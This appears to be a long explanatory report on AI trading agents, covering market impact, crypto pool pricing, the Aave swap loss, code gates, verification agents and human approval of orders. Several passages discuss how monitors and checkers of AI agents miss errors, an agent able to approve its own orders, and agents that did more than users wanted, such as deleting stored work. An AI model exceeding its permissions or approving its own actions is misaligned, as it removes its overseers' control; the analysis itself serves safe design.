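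No single one of the ten orders stands out as the cause, either. Nine agents alone would have moved the price by 0.6%, and the tenth adds only about 0.03 percentage points. Most of the extra price each agent pays comes from the others' purchases, which it can't see in advance. *Order flow and price formation* (2021) suggests that funds trade the same stock together mainly because their strategies are similar.

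The price rise may also be temporary. Bouchaud and colleagues describe impact as decaying towards zero after a metaorder ends. If that happens here and no good news arrives, the price will fall below what each of the ten agents paid for its shares.

### Trading slowly or quickly

*Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (Almgren and Chriss, 1999) gives the standard model for deciding how fast to trade. In the model, a trader must sell a fixed number of shares by a deadline. Selling quickly pushes the price down, but selling slowly leaves more shares exposed to price changes unrelated to the order.

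The model divides impact into two parts. Temporary impact affects only the shares that the trader is selling at that moment, and it grows with the speed of selling. Permanent impact lowers the price for all later sales. In the simple version of the model, where both grow in proportion to the amount sold, the total cost of permanent impact is the same for every schedule. The choice is then between temporary impact and risk, and the trader minimises

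expected cost + λ × variance of the cost

where λ expresses how much the trader dislikes uncertainty. The solution gives the number of shares still unsold at time t:

x(t) = X × sinh(κ(T − t)) / sinh(κT), with κ = √(λσ²/η)

Sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which grows roughly exponentially for larger values. η measures how steeply temporary impact rises with trading speed. If λ is zero, the trader sells at an even pace. Greater risk aversion or a more volatile stock raises κ and moves sales earlier, while a larger η spreads them out. With κT = 2, for example, the trader sells 41% of the shares in the first quarter of the time, then 26%, 18% and 14% in the next three quarters.

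Almgren and Chriss call the set of best schedules an efficient frontier, since each has the lowest expected cost for its level of uncertainty. An agent can't determine from market data which schedule to use, because the choice depends on λ, the weight given to uncertainty relative to expected cost, and that weight is a preference. If nobody sets λ, the agent will choose it without being told to.

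Selling evenly through a day with 2% volatility leaves the average price uncertain by about 1.15% (2% divided by the square root of 3). Under the square-root law, the average impact cost of an order for 1% of daily volume is only about 0.13%. A trader who spreads that order over the whole day to save part of the impact cost takes on a risk almost nine times as large as the entire cost.

The square-root law raises another doubt about trading slowly. In the model, slower trading reduces impact. But according to Bouchaud and colleagues, two orders of the same size have essentially the same impact whether they make up 0.1% or 1% of the market's trading while they last, even though the second finishes ten times sooner. An agent still has to give sellers time to return rather than send everything at once. *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment* tested removing different features of a market,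 and the square-root pattern broke down without order splitting or without new offers to replace those used up. The evidence that trading even more slowly brings further savings is weak.

### Prices on automated crypto exchanges

Many crypto exchanges have no order book. They hold a pool of two assets, such as dollars and a token, and a program sets the price from the amounts in the pool. The simplest rule is

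xy = k

where x is the number of dollars, y is the number of tokens and k stays constant during a trade. In a pool of $1,000,000 and 1,000 tokens, k is 1 billion and the quoted price is $1,000. A buyer who pays in $100,000 raises x to $1,100,000. To keep k constant, y must fall to 1,000,000,000 / 1,100,000 = 909.1, so the buyer receives 90.9 tokens. That is $1,100 per token, 10% above the quote. The next buyer sees a price of $1,210.

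If the pool has x dollars and the buyer adds d, the average price is above the quote by a fraction d/x. The buyer in the example adds a tenth of the pool's dollars and so pays 10% more than the quote, before fees. No amount of money can buy all the tokens, but a very large order can buy almost all of them at an extremely high price.

Splitting the order doesn't help by itself. Two back-to-back purchases of $50,000 also yield 90.9 tokens in total. If other traders sell tokens into the pool between the purchases until the price returns to $1,000, each purchase yields 47.6 tokens, for a total of 95.2.

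Other traders can also exploit an order they see coming, using a sandwich attack. Suppose someone spends $10,000 on tokens just before the $100,000 order. The $100,000 buyer then receives 89.2 tokens, about 1.9% fewer. The first trader then sells their tokens back at the higher price for about $12,070, a profit of roughly $2,000 before fees.

### The Aave swap of March 2026

On 12 March 2026, a customer of the crypto lending service Aave tried to exchange $50.4 million in a digital dollar, USDT, for Aave's own token, AAVE, and received about $36,000 worth. A person placed the order, with no AI agent involved. Aave and CoW Swap, the service that carried out the exchange, both published post-mortems. These largely agree on the facts, according to The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap* (2026), which quotes both.

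Coin Metrics' *A $50M DEX Swap With a $36K Outcome* traces the money through the public transaction record. The software first converted the dollars into a form of the cryptocurrency ether, worth about $38.2 million. It then sent all of that to a pool on the exchange SushiSwap that held only about $73,000. If half of the pool was AAVE, it held about $36,500 worth, and the formula predicts that a $38.2 million order would take 99.9% of that AAVE. The customer received close to that amount. The price of AAVE in the pool rose from about $118 to about $306,000.

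Others made most of the gain. According to Coin Metrics, a bot kept about $10 million from a sandwich attack, while the firm that arranged the transactions in that block received roughly $27 million to $30 million for including them. The Block cites another analysis that puts the firm's share at $34 million.

*CoW Swap Points to Legacy Code and Solver Failures in $50M Loss*, by yyctrader, reports that Aave called routing a large trade through a thin market "the primary root cause". CoW Swap described a longer series of failures. It relies on outside firms, called solvers, to find a route for each order. The best early offers would have returned $5 million to $6 million, still a loss of about 90%, but an outdated limit in CoW Swap's checking software rejected them. The offer that passed was for about 329 AAVE. Later, a solver with a better route won two auctions but failed to complete the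 trade both times, then stopped bidding, which left only the worst route.

The order had a slippage tolerance, the largest gap the customer would accept between the quoted price and the final one. Aave's Grabina (2026) put it at 1.21% and explained that it covered only changes after the quote, which already included a price impact of 99%. With that tolerance, the customer could receive as little as about 325 AAVE against the quoted 329 AAVE. The customer got 327, according to Rekt's *Price Impact Kills*, so the trade stayed within the limit. An agent that checks only this tolerance would have let the order through, so it also has to compare the quote with a price from another source.

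Aave's website had shown a warning of 99.9% price impact, and the customer ticked a box on a phone to accept it. CoW Swap later called such a box "a blunt instrument when the stakes reach $50M", according to The Block. Aave now blocks exchanges with a price impact above 25% unless the customer turns the protection off in the settings. On a $50 million order, that limit still permits a loss of up to $12.5 million.

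### Why tests understate these costs

A backtest runs a trading strategy on past prices, which can't respond to the strategy's orders. If the record contains a price of $20.02, a simple backtest will let an agent buy a million shares at $20.02. In paper trading, the agent uses current market prices but simulated money, and its orders never reach other traders, so ten agents can each buy 1% of the day's volume without moving the price.

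Developers can add estimated costs to a test, but many leave out important ones. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) points out that a test charging only commission omits the spread, market impact, failed orders and delay. One system in that review, MarketSenseAI, deducts 0.05% per trade. For ROAR at $20, that is one cent a share, which covers only half the two-cent spread. Xia and colleagues found that only 47 of the 80 systems they examined had a reported rule for executing orders.

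*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) gives an idea of how much these assumptions can matter. It tested weekly decisions on the S&P 500 index, bitcoin and ether from May 2021 to May 2026. The return was 96.5% with ideal execution and 13.6% with realistic execution, where the system also rejected 62 orders. But the realistic version also had risk controls, so execution costs explain only part of the difference.

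Leaving out costs can also change which agent looks best. An agent that trades 50 times a day loses much more to the spread than one that trades once a week, so it may rank first when costs are left out and last when they are included. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) examines this by running twelve strategies on identical simulated prices under six sets of execution rules. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* adds that subtracting a cost from each recorded trade isn't enough when delays or a shortage of cash would have changed later trades. In those cases, researchers have to rerun the whole strategy.

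More realistic tests still have gaps. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) replays real order books from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and charges fees, but it doesn't model delay or the reactions of other agents. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) covers agents from the company Hygentra, but only 18% of the positions come from real trades. According to the paper, real orders may get worse prices than the simulated ones.

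The Moscow Exchange's 2026 trial of trading agents had the same basic weakness. *Мосбиржа впервые протестировала торговлю с помощью ИИ-агентов*, an article on the Russian news site RB.RU based on reporting by the newspaper Vedomosti, says that fifty teams each received 1 million virtual roubles to trade 20 shares. Their robots made more than 17,000 trades in two weeks. Most did better than the exchange's main index, but only five made a profit. The most active robot made over 2,500 trades and came last.

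The robot may have lost money because it traded so much, or because it chose bad trades. If each trade involved 5% of the account and cost 0.05% of the amount traded, 2,500 trades would use up 6.25% of the money. But RB.RU doesn't mention what costs the exchange charged, and one robot can't show a general link between activity and losses. Because the money was virtual, the trial also can't show how 50 agents trading the same 20 shares would have moved prices.

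The low number of profitable robots is also a poor measure of their skill. Most of them lost money but still beat the index, so the index must have fallen, and a robot that held mostly cash would have beaten it too. Two weeks is also too short to separate skill from luck. Developers would be unable to intervene in a later stage, which was due to end on 10 June, so the earlier results aren't clear evidence of how the agents perform alone.

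### What price limits and order slicing cost

With a limit of $20.03, the agent that wanted 1,500 shares of ROAR gets 500 straight away, and the order for the other 1,000 waits in the book. If the price then rises to $20.50, the agent has avoided $55 in impact costs but missed a gain of $470, or 47 cents on each of those 1,000 shares. If bad news arrives instead, sellers will fill the rest at $20.03. A limit order to buy is therefore more likely to be filled when the purchase turns out badly than when it would have gone well.

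When many agents buy at once, a price limit can leave much of what they want unbought. Suppose the ten agents from the earlier example each refuse to pay more than 0.3% above the starting price. Under the square-root law, the price reaches that level once they have bought 2.25% of the day's volume, because 2% × √0.0225 = 0.3%. They wanted to buy 10%, so on average each gets less than a quarter of its order. If some agents are faster, the slower ones may get nothing.

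Setting a slippage tolerance involves a similar choice. In the sandwich attack described above, the buyer received 1.9% fewer tokens than quoted. A 1% tolerance would have cancelled the purchase, while a 3% tolerance would have let it through. But a tight tolerance also cancels harmless orders when the price moves for ordinary reasons, and an agent that then raises the tolerance and retries gives up the protection.

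Slicing an order gives sellers time to post new offers, but the price may rise before the agent finishes buying. Slicing also does little about crowding if all ten agents spread their purchases over the same day, because the evidence from Bucci and colleagues links market impact to the day's total.

When two trades depend on each other, a partial fill can be worse than no fill. For example, an agent may buy ROAR and sell short a competitor's shares, betting that ROAR will do better. If only the short sale goes through, the account loses money whenever the competitor's shares rise, even if ROAR rises more. A fill-or-kill order prevents partial fills because the market must complete it in full at once or cancel it. It also rules out slicing, and CoW Swap listed a fill-or-kill order among the causes of the $50 million loss.

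## Automated checks and verification agents that halt trades

A price limit is an example of a code gate, a fixed rule in ordinary software that blocks any action that breaches a limit. Developers can place several gates between the agents and the broker. They can also add a verification agent, an AI agent that checks another agent's proposed action and approves, rejects or halts it. A gate can enforce any limit a developer can write down in advance, but it does not take into account the reasons for an order, which a verification agent can read.

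### One order at five gates

Suppose an account worth $20,000 holds 50 shares of ROAR and has an open order for another 50. The trader agent tries to buy $200 worth but confuses dollars with shares, and proposes buying 200 shares at $20.02, for a total of $4,004.

The size gate rejects the proposal because it exceeds the limit of $2,500 per order. The agent tries again with 100 shares, which cost $2,002. This order passes, although it is still ten times what the agent meant to spend, because a size gate only checks an order against a limit.

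Next, the price gate checks that the order's price is within 1% of the latest quote. The limit of $20.02 passes, but the gate would catch a misplaced decimal point, such as $200.20. If the connection to the market had failed and the software still showed the morning's price, the gate would compare the order with the same wrong price that the agent had used. A gate can reduce this risk by checking the age of the data. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes an agent that trades on prediction markets, with software that rejects orders based on stale data and orders for contracts outside an approved list.

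The exposure gate adds up the 50 shares in the account, the 50 in the waiting order and the 100 in the new one. The 200 shares are worth $4,004, just over a limit of 20% of the account, so the gate rejects the order. The size gate could not catch this because it checks each order separately. But an exposure gate depends on a correct record of holdings. In the TradeTrap test, a false record led an agent to keep selling, and a gate using the same record would have allowed the sales. The gate should therefore get the holdings directly from the broker. It may also need to group related positions, since several small bets can all lose at once. The prediction-market agent has a separate cap on the money placed on any one event.

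The agent now proposes 90 shares, which would pass all three gates. A frequency gate that allows two proposals an hour for each stock, counting rejected ones, stops this third attempt and can alert the owner. If a similar gate had allowed three purchases a day, the agent that took "every time" to mean every ten minutes would have spent $300 instead of $3,900. A frequency gate would not stop a single bad order.

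A maximum-loss gate calculates the most an order could lose. For shares bought with cash, that is the purchase price, so the gate adds little to a size limit, but for options it can matter far more than any other gate.

Some gates react to losses that have already happened. The prediction-market agent's software closes a position once it has lost a fixed fraction of its cost. It also stops opening new positions when the drawdown, the fall in the account's value from its peak, becomes too large:

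drawdown = (highest value − current value) / highest value

An account that has fallen from $20,000 to $17,000 has a drawdown of 15%. A gate based on drawdown limits a run of losses but can't prevent the first one. Gates can also do harm if they block a sale that would reduce a loss. For this reason, the trading agent described in *AllPath* (2026) has a gate that never blocks the closing of an option position.

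### Gates compared with instructions

A developer could write the same limits into the AI model's instructions, but the model may not follow them. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose et al., 2026) compared the two approaches in a simulated market. Two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the order book every 60 seconds during 12-minute sessions and replied with orders. In one task, the model had to act as a market maker, offering to buy and sell at the same time.

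Without gates, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions, when a new order matched one of its own waiting orders on the other side. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced this to 2 of 30. A gate that rejects such orders reduced it to zero, blocking 16 that Sonnet still proposed. The zero therefore shows that the gate worked, but not whether Sonnet had learned to avoid the mistake.

The reminder also reduced the number of trades Haiku completed, with no detectable benefit. Haiku rarely traded with itself even without the reminder.

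The full set of gates reduced Sonnet's completed two-sided trading by about 15%, although the task was legitimate. Of the 89 rejections, 63 came from a rule against having orders waiting at more than two prices on one side of the book, and only 9 came from the cap on the total size of waiting orders. A developer who wanted to recover the lost trades would look first at the rule on price levels and could leave the cap alone. In a separate task, buying 40 lots at low cost, neither model broke the conduct rules, but the cap lowered the share of the order that Haiku completed by 5 percentage points.

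The 15% depends on the rules and simulated market chosen for the study, so it isn't an estimate of the downside of gates at a real broker. But it does show that developers need to count rejections for each rule.

### The mistaken transfer of February 2026

On 22 February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger about $300 in cryptocurrency and sent its entire holding of a token instead. The agent valued the holding at about $250,000, according to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026). The cryptocurrency news site SolanaFloor valued it at about $441,000, and the agent's builder, pashpashpash, put it at roughly $450,000 in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The holding was 5% of the token's total supply, and selling that much at once would have pushed the price down, so these figures probably overstate what it would have fetched.

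The builder had given the agent a wallet with $50,000 and let it trade freely. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent about 52 million units. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who asked it for money online.

Then its session crashed because a tool's name exceeded the AI provider's 200-character limit. The builder had to start a new session with no memory of the old one, and told the agent to read its earlier conversations. The agent learned from these that it had a habit of giving tokens away, but not that it already owned 52 million of them. When a stranger asked for the equivalent of $320, it bought about $300 worth of tokens. It checked its balance only after the purchase, mistook the whole balance for what it had just bought, and sent everything.

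The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, attributes the transfer to a misunderstood request. According to the agent's builder, the agent understood the request but was wrong about its own balance. His account is better evidence because he went through the agent's records. He first suspected an attack but found none.

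A $500 cap on any transfer, enforced by ordinary code, would have blocked the mistake whatever its cause. The code could check each transfer using only the number of tokens and a current price, with no memory of earlier sessions. According to Finder, the agent had been instructed to "make no mistakes", which shows that an instruction is a poor substitute for a limit. A verification agent might have missed the error unless it compared the amount sent with the amount bought, because buying tokens for someone and then sending them is consistent behaviour.

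A cap on single transfers should be paired with a daily cap. If the only limit is, for example, $500 per transfer, an agent that repeats a mistake can still empty the wallet.

### Why the loss depends on the whole order

A spending cap works for transfers and for shares bought with cash, but not for all options. A US share option usually covers 100 shares. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell the shares at a fixed price, the strike, until a set date. The seller of the put receives a payment, the premium, and must buy the shares at the strike if the buyer chooses to sell.

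Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, give the example of an agent that expects a share to stay above $100. It sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys another with a strike of $95. After paying for the second put, it is left with $1 a share, or $100 in total. If the share price collapses, the agent must buy at $100 but can sell at $95, so it loses $5 a share minus the $1 it received:

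(5 − 1) × 100 = $400

This combination is called a spread. Without the protective put, the agent may have to pay $100 for shares that are worth nothing:

(100 − 1) × 100 = $9,900

| Share price when the options expire | Result with both puts | Result without the protective put |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | +$100 | +$100 |
| $98 | −$100 | −$100 |
| $95 | −$400 | −$400 |
| $80 | −$400 | −$1,900 |
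| $0 | −$400 | −$9,900 |

The table uses a $1 premium in both cases, as Wang and Saxena do, although an agent that never bought the protective put would keep slightly more. The results are the same as long as the share stays at or above $95, so an agent could skip the put many times before anyone noticed.

A gate on size would not catch the riskier order, because it contains one contract instead of two and brings money into the account instead of spending it. The danger is even greater with a call option, which gives its buyer the right to buy shares. Someone who sells a call without owning the shares has to deliver them at the strike however high the price has risen, so the possible loss has no limit.

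The gate therefore has to calculate the worst loss for the whole order combined with what the account already holds. Suppose the account holds the complete spread and the agent sells the $95 put. The sale raises the possible loss from $400 to nearly $9,900, but a rule that lets all closing orders through would allow it because it looks like closing a position. The same danger arises briefly if the broker handles the two puts separately and sells the first before buying the second. Sending both as one order, which the market fills together or not at all, avoids this.

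### What 26 options-trading systems check

In an October 2026 study, Wang and Saxena measured how many systems have such safeguards. They searched GitHub and found 765 projects. They used a keyword filter to narrow these to 468, read those, and kept the 215 in which a language model helped make options decisions. The field is very young, with 198 of the 215 projects created in 2026 and 129 appearing within two weeks of a programming competition that required options trading.

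The researchers then scored 26 systems on 18 safeguards. These included all eight broker interfaces for agents that they had found, both academic systems that met their criteria, and all seven open-source projects with at least 20 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users). They chose the other nine, all little-known projects, for the variety of their designs. A safeguard counted in full only if code, configuration or the platform's own rules enforced it outside the AI model. It counted in part if it was optional, if it relied on the model to follow an instruction, or if the agent itself could clear it.

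Of the 26 systems, 17 can execute an order without a mandatory human step. Ten have no confirmation step. The other seven have one, but the agent can complete it itself, it is off by default, or a setting can remove it. Thirteen systems can incur an unbounded loss, including six of the eight broker interfaces. The other two brokers, Robinhood and Alpaca, don't let agents sell uncovered options. An agent can still lose a lot of money there, for example if it has to buy shares at the strike price after they have fallen, but the loss is limited.

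Four of the systems that give agents no way to place orders only offer advice. Of the 22 that can place orders, 10 enforce a limit outside the model before an order goes out. This overstates the field's safety, because the researchers selected 6 of those 10 on the basis of their designs. Among the broker interfaces and the better-known open-source projects, only 4 of 15 enforce such a limit. Webull's interface contains limits on order size and value, but according to Wang and Saxena, the code that checks options orders never uses them.

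The limits that exist often don't cap losses. Of the 13 systems that can reach an unbounded loss, 4 cap the size of orders. Only 4 of the 22 systems that can trade calculate a maximum loss and enforce it before entering a trade.

Hostile text can distort an agent's orders, but none of the 26 systems authenticates its text sources. None cross-checks its market data against an independent source either, so an accidental fault in a price feed could also go unnoticed.

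The two best-protected systems each enforce eight safeguards but have hardly any users, with zero and three stars. No broker interface enforces more than three of the safeguards. Wang and Saxena propose that brokers restrict agents to orders with a finite loss, unless the customer gives separate permission that the agent can't grant itself. This would remove the unbounded losses at six of the eight broker interfaces without changing the agents.

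The scores describe what public documents and code contain, so a company may have safeguards that it hasn't published. One person did the scoring with help from AI models, and the researchers don't report how often a second person would have agreed. The study also leaves out the private systems of professional trading firms. Wang and Saxena found no public report of an actual loss by an autonomous options agent. Their results show how much such agents could lose, but not how often such losses happen.

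### What a verification agent can find

Suppose the account in the first example has no frequency gate, and the order for 90 shares of ROAR reaches a verification agent. The agent reads in the trader's report that the trader wanted to buy "$200 of ROAR", sees that the order is for $1,802, and halts the trade. None of the gates had the report to compare with the order. But if the report had a separate field for the intended amount, ordinary code could make this comparison faster and with the same result every time.

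A verification agent is more useful for checks that can't be written as fixed rules. It can detect that an order contradicts the report it is based on, that a news story is about a different company with a similar name, or that the conclusion doesn't follow from the figures. It can't predict whether the price will rise, so even when it judges the reasoning correctly, it can't tell whether the order will make money.

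The errors a verification agent finds also depend on what it can read. If it reads only the other agents' reports, it can only check whether they are consistent. It has to read the company's accounts to find that the analyst's profit figure of $4,200 is wrong.

*Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) argues against using a second language model as a safety filter because the model's output is partly random, which the paper describes as a problem under the American market-access rule. It proposes writing the limits in Lean 4, a programming language for mathematical proofs, so that an order goes out only if the software can prove that the order complies. The argument is convincing for limits on size and price. But a proof that an order is below $2,500 doesn't help if the customer wanted to spend $200, so the case against verification agents applies only where they replace fixed limits.

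### Vetoes and approvals

A verification agent that can only halt trades is less dangerous than one that can also approve them. Suppose the rules require a person's approval for every order above $1,000. An agent that can only veto checks these orders first and removes some of the bad ones, and the person can still stop those it misses. If the agent can also approve orders, it replaces the person, and every bad order it misses goes to the market.

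In two of the systems that Wang and Saxena scored, the AI model can only veto trades. In one, alpaca-options-agent, fixed code selects trades that comply with its limits, and the model can decline them but can't propose others. A faulty model could make this system miss good trades, but couldn't make it place an order that the code had not already accepted.

A veto can still cause losses when it blocks an order that would reduce risk. If an agent tries to sell a falling share and the verification agent halts the sale, the account keeps losing money. If the verification agent halts only the protective half of a spread, it creates the $9,900 risk described above. A verification agent therefore needs to judge linked orders together, and developers need to decide in advance what happens to a halted sale.

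Approval adds very little when it comes from the same agent that proposed the trade. The broker tastytrade requires agents to do a trial run before each order and submit the resulting code within 60 seconds. According to Wang and Saxena, the same agent can request and use the code. The step confirms that the order hasn't changed since the trial run, but it doesn't provide an independent review.

Verification agents that can approve actions are already common in programming. Anthropic describes an "auto mode" for its programming agent Claude Code, in which AI classifiers decide whether an action may go ahead, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic had recorded cases of agents doing more than the user wanted, such as deleting stored work after misreading an instruction. Auto mode has since become the default on four of the product's plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode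 is now the default in Claude Code*.

### Why most halts can be false

Suppose 1 order in 1,000 is bad. A checker catches 80% of the bad orders and wrongly halts 2% of the good ones. Out of 100,000 orders, 100 are bad, and the checker halts 80 of them. It also halts 2% of the 99,900 good orders, or 1,998. The share of halts that are justified is

80 / (80 + 1,998) ≈ 3.8%

or about 4%. For each bad order that the checker stops, it also stops about 25 good ones. The checker isn't useless, though. If a bad order costs $1,000 on average, stopping 80 of them saves $80,000, so the checker is worth having as long as a false halt costs less than about $40.

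The share of halts that are justified depends heavily on how common bad orders are. If 9.6% of orders were bad, the same checker would catch 77 bad orders in every 1,000 orders and wrongly halt 18 good ones, so about 81% of its halts would be justified. A developer who tests a checker on a set in which half the orders are bad will therefore see a much higher share of justified halts than its users will.

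Making a checker less strict reduces false halts but lets more bad actions through. In Anthropic's tests of auto mode, as summarised by the website gu-log (2026), the first stage of the system wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions, while the full system wrongly blocked 0.4%. But the share of unwanted actions missed rose from 6.6% with the first stage alone to 17% with the full system, in a set of only 52 examples.

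These rates come from programming, but they can illustrate the choice in trading. If 1 order in 1,000 is bad, about 1% of the first stage's halts would be justified, compared with 17% of the full system's. Over 100,000 orders, the full system would halt about 8,100 fewer good orders and let through about 10 more bad ones. It would be the better choice unless a bad order cost more than about 780 times as much as a false halt, which is unlikely for an account that trades $100 at a time but quite possible for one that sells uncovered options.

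### Errors that the checker shares

The 80% catch rate can also be misleading, because it may not apply to the errors that the other agents make. The five-step chain described earlier errs in 9.6% of decisions. If the checker catches 80% of these errors, it leaves

9.6% × 0.2 ≈ 1.9%

Now suppose that the checker uses the same AI model as the other agents and shares half of their errors. It catches none of these and 80% of the rest:

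4.8% + 4.8% × 0.2 ≈ 5.8%

Three times as many errors get through. The checker now catches only 40% of all errors, although it is no worse than before at finding those that it doesn't share. More generally, if the chain errs at a rate e, the checker shares a fraction s of the errors and it catches a fraction c of the others, then the rate left over is

e × [s + (1 − s)(1 − c)]

If the checker shares every error, all 9.6% remain.

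Using another company's model to check an agent's work helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When models judged other models' answers, they overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too.

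Newer tests show similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority often outvoted it.

Forecasts are closer to trading decisions than exam questions are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If three forecasts have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.77, averaging them reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

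These measurements make it unsafe to assume that s is close to zero, but they don't provide a value for it. They mostly cover cases where both models are wrong, and s also depends on how often the checker is right when the first model is wrong.

Choosing models that work differently can reduce the overlap in their failures. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how far the writing of 38 models shared patterns that a compression program could detect, then compared this with the models' wrong answers on ten other tests. On a scale where zero means no more agreement than chance, shared failures scored 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar pairs, about half as much but still above chance.

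In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), an AI model planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and other sessions then searched for them. Two reviews by the model that had written the material together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a model from another company together found 56.7%. The mixed pair would have found about 64% if its two reviewers had missed errors independently.

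The improvement may have come from the second model being better, not from it being different. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, which was the strongest reviewer in the test. The 56.7% was also among the best results of several possible pairings, the lowest of which was 44.7%. Song, the only author, could not check the records of the same-model reviews against the original output, and the study did not test trades. Still, the single reviews in the main comparison found only 37% and 43% of the errors, so the 80% assumed above may be too high.

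Reviewers also raised many false alarms. In every set-up, at least 64% of the problems they reported did not match a planted error, though some of these may have been real faults.

A different source of information can help more than a different model. Code that compares ROAR's reported profit with the company's accounts can find a mismatch without interpreting anything. A second price feed can show that a quote is frozen, and the broker's record can show that a reported holding is false, whichever AI model wrote the order.

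## What human review catches and why it is dropped

A person who reviews an order may know something the agents and the code can't look up. The account's owner might need the money next month, for example, or distrust a whole industry. But people review slowly, and they often approve things they should refuse. The value of their review also depends on whether it comes before or after the trade.

### Four forms of oversight

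Suppose again that an agent means to buy $200 of ROAR, about ten shares, and orders 200 shares instead. If the owner approves every action, the order waits until the owner accepts it. With approval of exceptions, the order waits only if it breaks a rule, such as a limit of $1,000 per order. With human monitoring, the order goes out at once and the owner gets a notification, which may come in time to stop the next order but not this one. With a review afterwards, the owner finds the 190 extra shares in the evening and sells them the next day.

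Some approval screens offer only yes or no, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares the ways people control agents. Others let the person correct the order before approving it, so the owner could change 200 shares to 10.

In this example, a review afterwards would be cheap. Selling the 190 shares costs $3.80 in spread, and a typical day's price move of 2% changes their value by about $76 in either direction. A review afterwards would not have helped the Aave customer, who had lost nearly all of $50 million by the time the exchange finished.

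### How many orders people can review

Three reviewers who take two minutes per order clear 90 orders an hour. If 300 orders arrive in one hour, 210 are still waiting at the end, and the last waits another 2 hours and 20 minutes even if no more arrive. A stock with a daily volatility of 2% typically moves 1.2% in that time. For ROAR that is 24 cents, twelve times its spread.

To keep up, the firm would need ten reviewers, most of whom would have little to do in a quiet hour. Otherwise its three reviewers would have to decide each case in 36 seconds instead of two minutes. Waymo had the same kind of backlog when its driverless cars' requests for human confirmation piled up during a power cut.

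### A trading agent with and without approval

The trading agent in *AllPath* at first needed human approval to change its own strategies, and later it didn't. It started in August 2026 with simulated money at real market prices. Ordinary code compares prices with written strategies, which contain rules such as selling everything if a share falls below $170. Each night an AI model reviews the day and can propose changes to these rules. It can't place orders during this review, and it can't give a strategy more freedom to trade without approval.

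From 11 to 27 August, all six proposals from the nightly review waited for a decision from the operator, Tian Zhang, who approved four and vetoed two. The median decision took 8.8 hours. The fastest took 11 minutes, and the slowest took 80.7 hours because it ran over a weekend.

One approved change corrected a mistake in units. The strategy for Nvidia shares allowed further purchases only while the holding was below 12, apparently meaning 12% of the account. But the software expressed holdings as fractions, so 12% was 0.12 and no holding could reach 12. The AI model noticed the problem, but the limit had no effect until Zhang accepted the correction, so in this case waiting for approval only delayed the repair.

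In both vetoed trades, share prices had risen above the strategies' buying levels, and the agent proposed buying near the current price instead. The proposals passed every check in the code, but Zhang rejected them, believing that semiconductor shares move in cycles and that the price would come back down. The software recorded the vetoes when they happened, but Zhang wrote down the reason only in September. The vetoes are evidence that a person can object on grounds the code doesn't contain, but the paper doesn't give the account's returns, so it is unclear whether they were profitable.

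From the evening of 27 August until 2 October, the nightly proposals needed only to pass the code gates. The agent made 56 revisions, each applied within about two minutes, and the gates rejected none. They checked that the strategy file hadn't changed in the meantime, that the version number went up, and that the revision left certain settings alone. They didn't assess whether a new rule was sensible, so the lack of rejections is little evidence that the revisions were good.

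Zhang continued to review the rules after they took effect, and removed 11 of the 19 that the agent had added on its own, a median of eight days after they were added. Four of those removals reflect one decision, because the agent had added the same rule to four strategies on one day and Zhang removed it from all four eight days later. Zhang may also have removed some sound rules while reorganising a strategy. But if Zhang would have refused all 11 at the outset, requiring approval would have prevented each from being in effect for about a week, while delaying the other revisions by several hours.

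Approving individual orders had a more direct cost, because prices moved while orders waited. Zhang approved eleven of the twelve share orders in the queue. The agent noted that approval took about 20 to 120 minutes when prices were moving a lot. A sale of Micron shares meant for a price above $1,050 went through at $1,038, and a purchase meant for below $1,030 went through at $1,034. The agent chose these examples because they went badly, so they don't show the average cost of waiting.

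The approval screen recalculates the price each time Zhang opens it, which is meant to reduce this problem. In the paper's demonstration, a rule proposes buying a share at $154.62, and the screen shows that the price has since risen by 6.2%. Without that figure, Zhang might approve a purchase that no longer made sense.

Some of the worst failures involved no proposal. For days, all four live strategies had the status "draft", so the monitoring code skipped them. This left their stop-loss rules, which sell a share after it has fallen to a set price, inactive, although every screen showed the strategies as normal. On another occasion, the broker's system returned a success message without an order number. The software recorded the orders as submitted and marked five single-use rules as used, but the trades never happened.

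Zhang found both problems by hand, the second by reading the trading journal. Having a person approve every order would not have prevented either problem, because a reviewer gets no request for a sale that the software never attempts. The software now labels unmonitored strategies on every screen and treats a reply without an order number as an error.

The paper covers one operator, Zhang, who is also its first author and knew the software far better than an ordinary customer would. No real money was at risk, which could have made Zhang more relaxed or less careful. Share prices also behaved differently in the two periods, so comparing the periods can't show which arrangement was safer.

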